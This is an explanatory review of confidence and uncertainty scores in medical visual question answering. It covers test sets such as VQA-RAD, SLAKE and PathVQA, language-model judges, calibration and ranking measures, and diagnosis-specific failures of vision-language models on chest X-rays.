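# Confidence Signals in Medical Visual Question Answering: Reliability, Calibration and Clinical Use

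## Medical visual question answering and why accuracy is not enough

Medical visual question answering (medical VQA) is the task of answering a question in ordinary language about a medical image. For example, a doctor gives a system a chest X-ray and asks whether it shows a pneumothorax, which is air between the lung and the chest wall that makes the lung collapse. The system answers "yes" or "no", usually with a sentence or two of explanation. That question is closed-ended because it has a fixed set of possible answers. An open-ended question, such as where a lesion is, takes a free-text answer.

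Medical visual question answering systems are often wrong, and their wrong answers tend to read just like their right ones. This is why researchers are interested in confidence scores, which are numbers meant to show how likely each answer is to be correct. An uncertainty score is meant to be higher when the answer is more likely to be wrong.

### How a model produces an answer

Most recent systems are vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text as input and write text. *A Survey of Medical Vision-and-Language Applications and Their Techniques* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes their usual parts. An image encoder divides the image into patches and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers. In one design, a small network then converts these vectors into the form the language model uses for words, and the system places them before the question. The language model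 thus receives the image as a series of extra tokens, the units that normally represent words or pieces of words.

The language model then computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. The system picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. For an image *X*, a question *Q* and an answer made of tokens *y*, the probability of the whole answer is the product of the steps:

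$$P(y_1,\dots,y_L \mid X,Q)=\prod_{t=1}^{L}P(y_t \mid X,Q,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

If the prompt asks for "yes" or "no" first, the first token gives the model's answer. Suppose the model assigns "Yes" a probability of 0.70 and "No" 0.20, with the rest spread over other tokens. "Yes" then has 0.70/0.90, or 78%, of their combined probability. Once the model has written "Yes", every later token depends on it, so the explanation will usually support that answer even if the X-ray does not.

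Older systems often combined the image and the question and chose an answer from a fixed list. This works well for short answers but badly for a detailed description of a lesion.

### The test sets

Most of what researchers know about confidence in medical VQA comes from a few public test sets, so how the questions were created matters.

Lau, Gayen and colleagues (2018), in *A dataset of clinically generated visual questions and answers about radiology images*, built VQA-RAD by showing images from a teaching archive to 15 clinical trainees, who wrote the questions they would ask a colleague. About 36% of these free-form questions are about whether something is present. Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2021), in *SLAKE*, had physicians pick questions from templates or rewrite them, in English and Chinese. Some of these questions require outside knowledge, such as which of the visible organs belong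 to the digestive system. They also balanced the answers, so a model gains little by always giving the most common one.

Both sets are small. *Location-Aware Fine-Grained Representation Learning for Medical Vision Foundation Models* (2026) lists 1,061 English test questions in SLAKE on 96 images, about eleven per image, and avoids the official VQA-RAD split because of data leakage between its training and test parts. Clinical relevance is also weak. Chen and colleagues complain in their survey that doctors and patients want to know about disease and don't typically ask whether an image contains the left lung.

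PathVQA is much larger because software wrote the questions. He, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *PathVQA*, took captions from pathology textbooks and an online library, used grammatical rules to turn them into questions, and proofread the results. To get questions with the answer "no", they swapped in a phrase from another caption. The method produces some odd questions. One example in the paper, "When are most scars gone?", comes from a caption about scars that fade after a year of abstinence and cannot be answered from the picture. The set first had 32,799 questions, and the later *Pathological Visual Question Answering* (2020) reports 32,795.

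*VQA-Med* (Ben Abacha, Hasan and colleagues, 2019), a competition dataset, also uses automatically generated questions, but a doctor and a radiologist checked the 500 test answers and corrected 15, including eight of the 125 about abnormalities. The broadest set, *GMAI-MMBench* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2024), turns the labels of 284 existing datasets into multiple-choice questions and excludes those that a reader could answer without the image.

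| Test set | Images | Size | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-RAD | CT, MRI and X-ray of head, chest and abdomen | 315 images, 3,515 questions | 11 types; 58% of the free-form ones closed-ended |
| SLAKE | CT, MRI and X-ray of five body regions | 642 images, 14,028 questions | 10 types; open- and closed-ended |
| PathVQA | Pathology | 4,998 images, about 32,800 questions | Half yes/no, half open-ended |
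| VQA-Med-2019 | Radiology | 4,200 images, 15,292 questions | Type of scan, plane, organ system, abnormality |
| GMAI-MMBench | 38 image types | About 26,000 questions | Multiple choice, 18 clinical tasks |

Scores on these sets are hard to compare between papers. On VQA-RAD, *MedUAG* (2026) reports 65.0% for GPT-4.1, while *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) reports 33.5% for the newer GPT-5 and 45.8% for Claude Fable 5, the best of its four models. The gap is wider on PathVQA, where the same papers report 55.5% for GPT-4.1 and 5.3% for GPT-5. Half of PathVQA's questions are yes/no, so guessing on the full set would score far above 5.3%. The two papers must have used different questions or different marking.

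Marking rules vary. Lau and colleagues gave half a point for "right lung" where the reference answer was "right upper lobe"; the VQA-Med competition required an exact match; the *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) measures how much the words of the answer overlap with those of the reference. This variation affects any test of a confidence score, because every answer must be marked right or wrong.

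Progress is easier to track on GMAI-MMBench because its answer options are fixed. GPT-4o scored 54% on it in 2024, and *Sage-Med* (2026) lists InternVL3.5, an open model with eight billion parameters, at 60.5% on the test split.

### What a confidence score is for

Suppose a hospital knows that its system answers 80% of questions correctly. A radiologist looking at one particular answer still has no idea whether it belongs to the 80% or the 20%. A confidence score could help in three ways:

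- The hospital could display it beside the answer, for the clinician to weigh.
- It could use the score to order the work, so that a radiologist checks the least confident answers first.
- It could let answers above some threshold skip review and pass the rest to a clinician, which researchers call deferral.

*Hallucination filtering in radiology vision-language models using discrete semantic entropy* tests a method close to the last of these. The method samples 15 answers to each question, measures how much they differ in meaning, and drops questions whose answers differ too much.

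Each use requires something different from a confidence score. A displayed score needs calibration, meaning that answers marked 80% should be right 80% of the time. A score used to order the work needs discrimination, the ability to rank correct answers above incorrect ones. A score used to skip review needs a threshold above which the error rate is acceptable. High accuracy guarantees none of these, because it doesn't show which answers are wrong.

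Suppose two systems each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly, and a hospital accepts the 60 most confident answers from each. In system A, all 20 errors are among the 40 least confident answers, so the hospital accepts none of them. System B's errors are spread evenly across confidence levels, so 12 of its 60 accepted answers are wrong, the same one-in-five rate the hospital could expect from picking 60 answers at random.

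When the reviewers check the remaining 40 answers, they find 20 errors from system A and eight from system B. If they correct every error they find, the hospital ends up with 100 right answers from system A and 88 from system B. System B could display a perfectly calibrated score of about 80% on every answer, and the reviewers still wouldn't know which answers to check.

A system would do worse than system B if all 20 errors were among its 60 most confident answers. A third of the accepted answers would then be wrong, and the reviewers would spend their time checking 40 correct ones.

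### A finding that the average hides

Errors can also be concentrated in one kind of question. The best team in the 2019 VQA-Med competition scored 62.4% overall, but its accuracy was about 81% for the type of scan, 77% for the plane, 74% for the organ system and 18% for abnormalities, the category that matters most to the patient. Exact matching probably explains part of the drop, because it can mark a correct free-text diagnosis wrong for being worded differently. The category figures here are four times those printed by Ben Abacha and colleagues, who divide each score by four so that the categories add up to the total.

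*Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models* (Kale and Bajwa, November 2026) examines performance on individual diagnoses. Kale and Bajwa tested five open-weight models, with two to seven billion parameters, on 6,048 yes/no questions. The X-rays came from ChestX-ray14, a public collection with labels that software extracted from radiology reports. For each of seven findings, they used 432 X-rays with the finding and 432 without, balanced by sex and age, so a model that always answers "no" scores 50%. One of the five, MedVLM-R1, did almost exactly that. For the other four, the table gives overall accuracy and recall (the share of X-rays with the finding that the model caught) for pneumothorax and for nodules, which are small round spots in the lung.

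| Model | Accuracy, all findings | Pneumothorax recall | Nodule recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | 69.8% | 37.7% | 43.3% |
| Lingshu-7B | 62.0% | 67.1% | 53.9% |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 53.4% | 0% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 51.8% | 0% | 1.2% |

HuatuoGPT-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL missed all 432 pneumothoraces, and their written explanations gave no indication of the errors. Qwen2.5-VL, for example, would correctly describe the sign of a collapsed lung and then report that it was absent.

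The title slightly overstates the performance of these two models, whose averages of 53.4% and 51.8% are poor on a test where random guessing would score 50%. MedGemma is the better example, because it had the highest accuracy of the five models but still missed 62% of the pneumothoraces. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, it caught 95% of cases but wrongly flagged about 68% of the X-rays without it. Also, few real collections have equal numbers of positive and negative X-rays. In SIIM-ACR, the study's second dataset, 22.2% of the X-rays show a pneumothorax, so a model that always answered "no" would have a respectable-looking accuracy of nearly 78%.

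The prompt could have pushed the models towards "no", so Kale and Bajwa tried four wordings. When they demanded a one-word answer, HuatuoGPT-Vision's recall rose to 79.2% on nodules but reached only 6.2% on pneumothorax. They treat this as a control within one model, and it does show that the same prompt can draw out a "yes" for findings other than pneumothorax. But the higher recall on nodules is not evidence that the model can recognise them. False positives rose by about as much, so the model was mostly just saying "yes" more often.

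Chest drains are a subtler worry, because a model that answers "yes" to pneumothorax may have recognised the drain instead. Doctors treat a pneumothorax by putting this tube into the chest, and some ChestX-ray14 images labelled "pneumothorax" show a lung that has already re-expanded with the tube still in place, so "no" might be a fair answer. Kale and Bajwa asked two of the models to look for a drain in 150 images labelled positive for pneumothorax, and each reported one in just over half. On the same images, MedGemma still found 35% of the pneumothoraces and Qwen2.5-VL found none.

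SIIM-ACR provides a firmer check because radiologists outlined each pneumothorax by hand. HuatuoGPT-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL again missed all 432, including the 144 largest, while Lingshu found 86.1% and MedGemma 47.0%. Even the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL found only 19 of the 432 pneumothoraces in ChestX-ray14. All of these are open-weight models answering yes/no questions, so the exact figures should not be assumed to apply to the leading proprietary systems.

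A confidence score should catch this sort of failure, but it did not here. Kale and Bajwa measured confidence from the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". On the 864 pneumothorax questions, Qwen2.5-VL's average confidence was 97.6%, but it answered only half of them correctly. Lingshu, which a different team built from the same base model, had an average confidence of 84.1% and an accuracy of 76.7%.

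### Two kinds of uncertainty

A low score can have two quite different causes. The image may be ambiguous, so that a faint line could be the edge of a lung or a fold of skin, and experts would disagree about it. Or the image may be clear and the model may not know how to read it. Researchers call the first aleatoric uncertainty and the second epistemic uncertainty. *The Role of Model Confidence on Bias Effects in Measured Uncertainties* (2025) defines them for VLMs: epistemic uncertainty reflects a lack of knowledge, whereas aleatoric uncertainty lies between several valid answers and would remain even with perfect knowledge. The paper works with entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible answers, and splits the total like this:

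$$\text{Entropy}=\text{Epistemic entropy}+P(\text{correct})\times\text{Aleatoric entropy}$$

Suppose a model is asked whether an X-ray shows a pneumothorax and gives "yes" and "no" a probability of one half each. The entropy is one bit, whatever the X-ray shows. If the X-ray is so unclear that both answers are valid, the whole bit is aleatoric. If it plainly shows a pneumothorax, only "yes" is valid and the whole bit is epistemic.

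The hospital should handle the two cases differently. In the ambiguous case, a second X-ray or a CT scan may settle the question, while sending the same image to a radiologist may only produce another doubtful reading. In the other case, the radiologist will see the answer at once.

People find some of these questions hard too. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026), three human readers scored 58.8%, 73.8% and 81.3% on 80 questions about chest X-rays. One of them also reviewed 22 cases, drawn mainly from the models' most confident wrong answers, and classified them as ambiguous, clear model failures or other. A confident answer marked wrong is therefore not necessarily a clear mistake by the model.

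Separating the two kinds of uncertainty requires extra information. The entropy split above needs someone to mark which answers are valid, and nobody can do that for a new patient. *FUSE* (2026) estimates the two parts without such labels. It treats the encoder's output as a noisy reading of the image and question, and considers many versions of what the true reading might be. It counts variation in the model's answers for a fixed reading as epistemic, and variation in the average answer across readings as aleatoric. Other methods reword the input or add models, but *Mind the Ambiguity* (2026), on medical question answering with language models, argues that the repeated runs make them too slow for real-time use. It also notes that scores for total uncertainty get markedly worse when the question is ambiguous.

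A score based on entropy would miss Qwen2.5-VL's failure on pneumothorax. The model could not do the task, which is ignorance in the ordinary sense, but its answers split 97.6% to 2.4%, which gives an entropy of only about 0.16 bits. Dividing that entropy into two parts would not have revealed the problem, because the total was already so small.

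## How a confidence score is tested against correct answers

To test whether a confidence score catches failures like Qwen2.5-VL's, researchers run the model on a test set, record a score for each answer, label each answer right or wrong, and measure how well the scores match the labels. Labeling errors distort this measurement. A hospital wants a wrong answer to get a low score, but that low score counts against the method if the answer was mislabeled as right.

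### Labelling the answers

Multiple-choice answers are the easiest to mark. *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA* (Fazla, Testoni and colleagues, 2026) used them for this reason when testing eight uncertainty scores on 12 models. The researchers sampled ten answers for each of up to four orderings of the options and took the majority answer. They extracted the chosen letter from most responses with a text pattern and from some of the others with a language model. Neither method found an option in 7.9% of the responses from Qwen2.5-VL-72B. Across the models, some of these failures were refusals to answer, which may be the clearest sign of doubt a model can give but contain no option to mark.

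Free-text answers are harder to mark as right or wrong. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi, 2026) gives the example of "the cardiac silhouette is enlarged", which exact matching would reject if the reference answer is "heart". Counting shared words is less strict, but it can accept wrong answers. An answer that puts a fracture in the left leg instead of the right shares nearly every word with the reference, and so does one that differs only by the word "not".

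Most recent studies use a language model as a judge, which receives the question, the reference answer and the model's answer and decides whether the two answers mean the same thing. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (Byun, Corbeil and colleagues, 2026) asks the judge for a single word, yes or no. Other judges give one to five stars, which is more informative but awkward for testing confidence, because someone must decide whether three stars counts as correct.

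Testing a confidence score requires a reference answer, because a model checking its own answers can miss most of its errors. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six models check their own answers from the image and question alone, and the models accepted 71.0% of the wrong ones. Each model was also more likely to accept its own errors than those of the other models.

In *SURE-VQA*, Kahl, Erkan and colleagues (2024) tested whether a judge that has the reference answer agrees with people better than word counting does. Five people rated answers to 100 open-ended questions from each of three datasets, excluding answers that matched the reference exactly. The researchers compared these ratings with each automatic score using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two sets of ratings put the answers in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated.

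The language model Gemma, used as a judge, beat the best word-matching score by 0.15 on SLAKE and by 0.21 on OVQA, which has many questions about bones. Word matching was ahead by 0.03 to 0.08 on MIMIC-CXR-VQA, a set of chest X-ray questions, where it works well because the reference answers are lists of findings from a fixed set. Medical training did not help the judges. Two versions of BioMistral, a medical language model, were among the worst, and so was Prometheus, a model built for grading.

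Kahl and colleagues picked Gemma because it agreed best with these same ratings, so its lead is probably slightly overstated. On SLAKE and OVQA, Gemma also agreed with the human average better than the raters agreed with one another. This doesn't mean Gemma marks answers better than a person does, because the average of five people's ratings varies less than one person's ratings and is easier to agree with.

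### Checking the judge

Audits of judges usually report the share of labels on which the judge and a person agree, together with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. If the judge and the person each mark a random 90% of answers as wrong, we expect them to agree on 82% of all answers, and that level of agreement gives a kappa of 0. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1.

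Khanmohammadi and colleagues published the most detailed audit of a judge model. Their judge, GPT-5 mini, also receives the image. On 128,613 answers to closed-ended questions, it agreed with a string-matching program 97.9% of the time. One of the researchers examined 150 of the 2,682 disagreements and sided with the judge in 91.3% of them, so most were the program's mistakes.

The same researcher labelled 200 free-text answers without seeing the judge's verdicts and agreed with the judge on 96.5% of them, a kappa of 0.93. The researcher accepted 99 of the 100 answers the judge had accepted and six of the 100 it had rejected, so the judge is slightly strict. Correcting for this matters most on datasets where the judge rejects the most answers. The correction raises accuracy on SLAKE's open-ended questions from 56.7% to 59.3%, but on PathVQA's from about 18% to 22.5%, a quarter more correct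 answers.

Rerunning the judge with the same instructions changed 5.5% of the labels, about as many as rewording the instructions did.

The researcher was not a medical expert, and no clinician reviewed the labels. Jin and colleagues did use an expert, who agreed with their judge on 98 of 100 answers. But that expert also compared answers with the reference, so neither audit shows that the reference itself is right. *RadImageNet-VQA* (2025), a dataset of CT and MRI questions, was checked more carefully, by two reviewers who could mark an answer as more precise than the reference or say they did not know.

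Judges agree less with medical experts when the reference answer isn't enough to decide whether a response is correct. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) used open-ended exam questions that could have correct answers other than the one in the key, so the judge needed medical knowledge. Its kappa with medical experts was 0.649. For broader medical advice, *AI Consilium* (2026) recommends checking a judge against physicians separately for each criterion, because a judge that assesses factual completeness well may still miss unsafe treatment.

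### Strict and lenient judges

Byun and colleagues compared three judges on the same 500 answers. An expert labelled 125 of them: the 90 that at least one judge accepted and 35 of the 410 that all three rejected. Precision is the share of a judge's accepted answers that the expert also accepted. Recall is the share of the expert's accepted answers that the judge also accepted.

| Judge | Answers accepted, of 500 | Precision | Recall |
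|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 64 | 90.6% | 75.3% |
| Qwen3-30B | 86 | 86.0% | 96.1% |
| GPT-5 | 45 | 95.6% | 55.8% |

The same answers would be 9% accurate with GPT-5 as the judge and 17% accurate with Qwen3-30B. GPT-5 was often too literal. For example, it rejected "no disease" where the reference was "none". The precision figures hold for all 500 answers because the expert saw every answer that any judge had accepted. Recall is less certain because the expert saw few of the answers that all three judges rejected.

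Byun and colleagues used Qwen3-4B as the judge for their main results. They reasoned that crediting wrong answers inflates accuracy, whereas rejecting good ones only makes the results conservative. But rejecting good answers also makes a model look more overconfident than it is, because it lowers the measured accuracy. The effect seems small here. In the labelled sample of 500, the expert accepted 13 more answers than Qwen3-4B did, a difference of 2.6 points in accuracy, while the eight models' average confidence exceeded their accuracy by 19 to 34 points.

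A judge that is too strict on one task can be too lenient on another. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), which tested whether AI responses were appropriate when important facts were missing, GPT-5.5 was too lenient as a judge 16 times and too strict once. The other three judges were also lenient. Combining the judges did not help much. Requiring all four to approve a response gave a kappa of 0.56 with the stricter of two clinicians, compared with 0.55 for the best single judge. Researchers therefore have to measure a judge's bias on their own task.

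### Measures of calibration

Once the labels are ready, each answer *i* has a confidence *c*ᵢ between 0 and 1 and a label *y*ᵢ, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Expected calibration error (ECE) groups the answers into bins by confidence, usually ten bins of equal width. For each bin *B*ₘ it takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy, and then averages the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

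$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

An ECE of 0.10 means that confidence and accuracy differ by ten percentage points on average. ECE is useful if a hospital wants to display the confidence score, because a clinician who reads "90%" will assume the answer has a 90% chance of being correct.

Suppose a model answers 75 of 100 questions correctly and gives every answer a confidence score of 0.75. All the answers fall into one bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 0.75, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0. But the score is useless for choosing which answers to check, because it is the same for correct and incorrect answers.

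Suppose a model answers 75% of questions correctly, and its confidence score is 0.99 for every correct answer and 0.98 for every wrong one. A threshold between those values would separate right from wrong perfectly. But both values fall into the top confidence bin, where average confidence is 0.75 × 0.99 + 0.25 × 0.98 = 0.9875 and accuracy is 0.75. The expected calibration error (ECE) is therefore 0.2375, which is very poor. If these scores were displayed on a screen, a clinician would see "98%" beside every wrong answer.

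Adaptive calibration error (ACE) uses bins that each hold the same number of answers. With *R* such bins, it is the plain average of the gaps:

$$\text{ACE}=\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\bigl|\text{acc}(r)-\text{conf}(r)\bigr|$$

With ten bins, the split score has an ACE of 0.2515, slightly higher than its ECE because most bins contain only right or only wrong answers. The flat score is perfectly calibrated overall, but its ACE cannot fall below 0.05 because each bin holds ten answers and cannot contain exactly 7.5 correct ones. Small bins always add some error of this kind.

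The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between confidence and label:

$$\text{Brier}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i-y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better. A wrong answer adds more to the sum when confidence is higher, with 0.96 added at a confidence of 0.98 and 0.56 at 0.75. The Brier score depends on both calibration and ranking, so it suits a choice between two confidence scores that a hospital might display. It is a poor guide for choosing a score to use with a threshold, since the flat score gets a better result (0.1875) than the split score (0.2402).

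### Measures of ranking and of accepted errors

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. Take every pair made of one correct and one incorrect answer. AUROC is the share of pairs in which the correct answer has the higher score, with ties counting as half:

$$\text{AUROC}=\frac{1}{n_{+}n_{-}}\sum_{i:\,y_i=1}\;\sum_{j:\,y_j=0}\Bigl(\mathbf{1}[c_i>c_j]+\tfrac12\,\mathbf{1}[c_i=c_j]\Bigr)$$

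Here *n*₊ and *n*₋ are the numbers of correct and incorrect answers. The example has 75 × 25 = 1,875 pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. The flat score is the same for both answers in every pair, so its AUROC is 0.5. The split score is higher for the correct answer in every pair, so its AUROC is 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so replacing 0.99 and 0.98 with 0.6 and 0.1 would not change it. AUROC suits a hospital that wants radiologists to check the lowest-confidence answers first.

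It is less helpful for deciding which answers can skip review, because it gives the same weight to pairs of answers that the hospital would never accept. A direct measure starts from a threshold *t*. Coverage is the share of answers at or above the threshold, and selective risk is the error rate among them:

$$\text{Coverage}(t)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[c_i\ge t],\qquad \text{Risk}(t)=\frac{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[c_i\ge t]\,(1-y_i)}{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[c_i\ge t]}$$

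Lowering the threshold raises coverage and usually raises risk. Plotting risk against coverage gives the risk-coverage curve. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) traces the idea of withholding doubtful predictions to Chow (1970) and credits Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) with formalising the curves for deep classifiers.

The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) condenses the curve into one number. Sort the answers from most to least confident, find the error rate among the top one, the top two and so on, and average:

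$$\text{AURC}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\text{error rate among the }k\text{ most confident answers}$$

For the split score, the error rate is zero until the 76th answer and then climbs to 25%, which gives an AURC of 0.035. This is the lowest AURC possible with 25 wrong answers, because they must all be included eventually and the split score includes them last. For the flat score, the order is arbitrary, so the expected AURC is 0.25.

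The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) falls when a model makes fewer errors, even if its confidence score is no better at finding them. Some papers therefore subtract the AURC of a perfect ranking. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026), which deals with a different task, reports an AURC of 0.0128, of which 0.0100 is excess over a perfect ranking. The curve itself is easier to interpret. In that paper, the error rate was 7.3% for all 1,218 answers, 2.6% for the most confident 80%, and zero for the most confident 35%.

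| Measure | Flat score | Split score | Clinical use it could serve |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, ten bins | 0 | 0.2375 | Displaying a percentage |
| ACE, ten bins | 0.05 at best | 0.2515 | Displaying a percentage when most scores are close together |
| Brier score | 0.1875 | 0.2402 | Choosing between scores to display |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 | Ordering answers for review |
| Risk at 75% coverage | 25% expected, with ties broken at random | 0% | Letting some answers skip review |
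| AURC | 0.25 expected | 0.035 | Comparing scores before choosing a threshold |

Real scores also compare differently on these measures, though less dramatically. Khanmohammadi and colleagues tested two probes, small networks trained to predict correctness from a model's internal states. On SLAKE their AUROCs were almost equal, at 0.681 and 0.695, but their ECEs were 3.1% and 20.3%. A hospital could use either probe to prioritize its work but should display only the first probe's scores. Neither AUROC nor ECE is enough to justify skipping review. *Answer or Defer?* (2026) notes that the nine scores in that comparison differ most in the high-confidence region, where a clinician would act on them.

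### How the labels change these measures

A judge's mistakes change the test results for the split score, even though the model's answers and scores stay the same. If a strict judge rejects five of the correct answers, accuracy falls to 70%, ECE rises from 0.2375 to 0.2875, and AUROC drops from 1 to 0.917. If a lenient judge instead accepts five of the wrong answers, ECE improves to 0.1875 and AUROC drops to 0.969.

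Grading mistakes unrelated to confidence pull AUROC towards 0.5, but mistakes correlated with confidence can raise it. For example, if a model's most confident errors are also its most fluent, and a judge tends to accept fluent errors, the confidence score will appear to identify correct answers better than it does.

In *Rethinking Correctness for Uncertainty Estimation in Clinical Prediction with Vision–Language Models*, Zhu, Liang and Zhu (September 2026) measured how the rule used to judge correctness changes the AUROC of uncertainty scores. Three models used health records to predict new diagnoses over the coming year, where an emergency patient would go next, and a patient's conditions on leaving intensive care. Two researchers labelled 450 of these predictions for correctness. Zhu and colleagues then compared eight automatic rules by how well each agreed with the human labels and how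 far it moved the AUROC of four uncertainty scores from its value under those labels.

Exact matching did best, changing AUROC by 0.005 on average. BEM, a small model trained to recognise equivalent answers, changed it by 0.017, and a language-model judge changed it by 0.021. The judge accepted every correct prediction, but also 16 of the 221 incorrect ones, all of them among the 30 that the researchers had classed as invalid or uncertain. These errors are a problem for testing an uncertainty score, because such a score should flag vague or undecided answers.

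On the full set of 23,254 predictions, the choice of rule for judging correctness changed AUROC by as much as 0.146 and reversed the order of some uncertainty scores. For the intensive-care task, LogTokU had a higher AUROC than Self-Certainty with the judge's labels (0.586 versus 0.525) but a lower one with BEM's (0.440 versus 0.512).

The largest differences in AUROC all involve BEM. Exact matching and the judge never differ by more than 0.023 in the study's main comparison, so choosing between them matters less than the headline figure suggests. The result favoring exact matching also has a narrow scope. In every task, the models had to name labels from a fixed list, and only the emergency task used images, which were heart tracings. Exact matching would reject many correct free-text answers about a scan.

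### When ECE misleads

ECE works best when scores are spread between 0 and 1, but medical VQA models often give nearly every answer a score close to 1. Byun and colleagues point out that most answers then fall into one or two bins, leaving too few in the other bins for reliable estimates. They therefore use ACE as their main measure.

ACE doesn't solve the deeper problem that crowded scores give both measures little information. When almost all scores fall in the top bin, ECE is close to average confidence minus accuracy. On SLAKE's yes/no questions, Qwen3-VL-32B had an average confidence of 100.0%, based on how often 20 sampled answers agreed, and an accuracy of 80.3%. Its ECE and ACE both equaled the gap between confidence and accuracy, 0.197, and its AUROC was 0.500. Subtracting 0.197 from every score would reduce the ECE to about zero, but the scores would still not help anyone identify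 wrong answers.

ECE can also miss errors that cancel within a bin. Suppose a model assigns a confidence of 0.9 to each of 100 answers. It correctly answers all 50 questions about the type of scan and 40 of the 50 about abnormalities. ECE is 0 because 90 of the 100 answers are right, but on abnormalities the model is wrong twice as often as its confidence implies. Computing ECE separately for each kind of question would reveal this, although each estimate would be based on fewer answers.

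Some scores are not on a scale from 0 to 1. The negative log-probability of an answer ranges from zero to infinity, as does the spread of repeated answers represented as vectors. The entropy of repeated answers to a five-option question can reach 1.61 in natural units. AUROC and AURC can use such scores without rescaling, provided the sign is reversed where needed so that higher values mean more confidence. ECE and the Brier score require values between 0 and 1, because a score of 3.2 cannot be meaningfully compared with an accuracy of 75%.

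Researchers must first convert the score to a 0-to-1 scale, and their choice of conversion affects the result. One simple method divides each uncertainty by the largest in the test set and subtracts the result from 1. If the largest is 1.0, an uncertainty of 0.5 becomes a confidence of 0.5. If the test set also included an answer with an uncertainty of 2.0, the same 0.5 would become a confidence of 0.75. The original answers would stay in the same order, so their AUROC would not change, but ECE could be quite different.

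Khanmohammadi and colleagues avoid the problem by reporting no ECE for their two scores based on token probabilities. Fazla and colleagues report an ECE for all eight of their scores. For Molmo-72B, an open-weight model, a score based on the spread of answers has an ECE of 10.8% and an AUROC of 55.0%, while one based on the probability of the chosen option has an ECE of 34.6% and an AUROC of 59.8%. The AUROCs can be compared directly, but each ECE also depends on how the score was converted, so the lower ECE does not show that the spread of answers is inherently better calibrated.

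### Small test sets and shared images

The public test sets are small enough for chance to affect the results. VQA-Med-2019 has 500 test questions, but only 64 are yes/no questions by Byun and colleagues' count. If a model gets 75% of those right, the 95% margin of error on its accuracy is about 11 points. For a confidence score with an AUROC of 0.60 on the same questions, a standard approximation gives a margin of roughly 0.16, so the score could be no better than guessing or could be fairly good.

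On the 64 yes/no questions from VQA-Med, agreement among sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.762 for InternVL3-8B and 0.463 for the larger InternVL3-38B. On all 670 yes/no questions from three test sets, the AUROCs were 0.663 and 0.662. The gap on VQA-Med may be partly real, but it is weak evidence because it is an extreme result picked from dozens of small comparisons.

Estimates of selective risk are the least certain, because a strict threshold leaves few answers to count. If a hospital accepts 30 answers in a trial and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 9.5% at the 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 accepted answers with no errors.

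Questions that share an image make matters worse. If an X-ray is blurred or shows a rare disease, a model may get several questions about it wrong together, so 11 questions about one image tell researchers less than 11 questions about different images. The usual correction multiplies the variance by

$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

where *m* is the number of questions per image and *ρ* is the correlation between results on the same image. With SLAKE's 11 or so questions per image, a correlation of 0.2 would triple the variance and make the error bars 1.7 times as wide, so its 1,061 English test questions would be worth about 350 independent ones. Researchers can allow for this by resampling whole images, instead of single questions, when they estimate the margin of error.

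Using the wrong unit of analysis can change a conclusion. Khanmohammadi and colleagues had five models answer each SLAKE question. They then used Learn-then-Test, a procedure for choosing a threshold with a statistical guarantee, to find what share of answers a hospital could accept with an error rate of at most 20%. For one of their probes, treating every answer as independent gave 26.9%, while using the question as the unit gave 6.0% and using the image gave zero.

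## Token probabilities and the confidence a model states

The confidence signals that take the least compute come from a single answer. The answer's token probabilities show how strongly the model favored it over the alternatives. A hospital can also ask the model how confident it is, or whether its answer is right. These signals measure different things and require different levels of access to the model.

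### The probability of the chosen option

For a yes/no question, the usual signal is the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No", which measures how strongly the model prefers one answer to the other. Before calculating this share, *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* adds up the probabilities of different spellings, such as "Yes", "yes" and "YES", so that a model does not appear less certain because it splits its probability among them.

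To use token probabilities, a hospital needs access to them. Anyone running an open-weight model has this access, but with a commercial model it depends on the company. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025) had to leave the Claude and Gemini models out of *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* because in May 2024 their interfaces did not return these probabilities.

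Some interfaces return only the most probable tokens, which can leave out some answers when there are many options. Sinhal, Sinhal and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Verbalized Confidence in a Medical Vision-Language Model for Selective Prediction*, asked a model to choose among nine tissue types and requested the 20 most probable tokens. All nine types appeared among the 20 for only about half of the images. When a type is missing, its probability is left out of the total, which makes the chosen type look more probable than it was.

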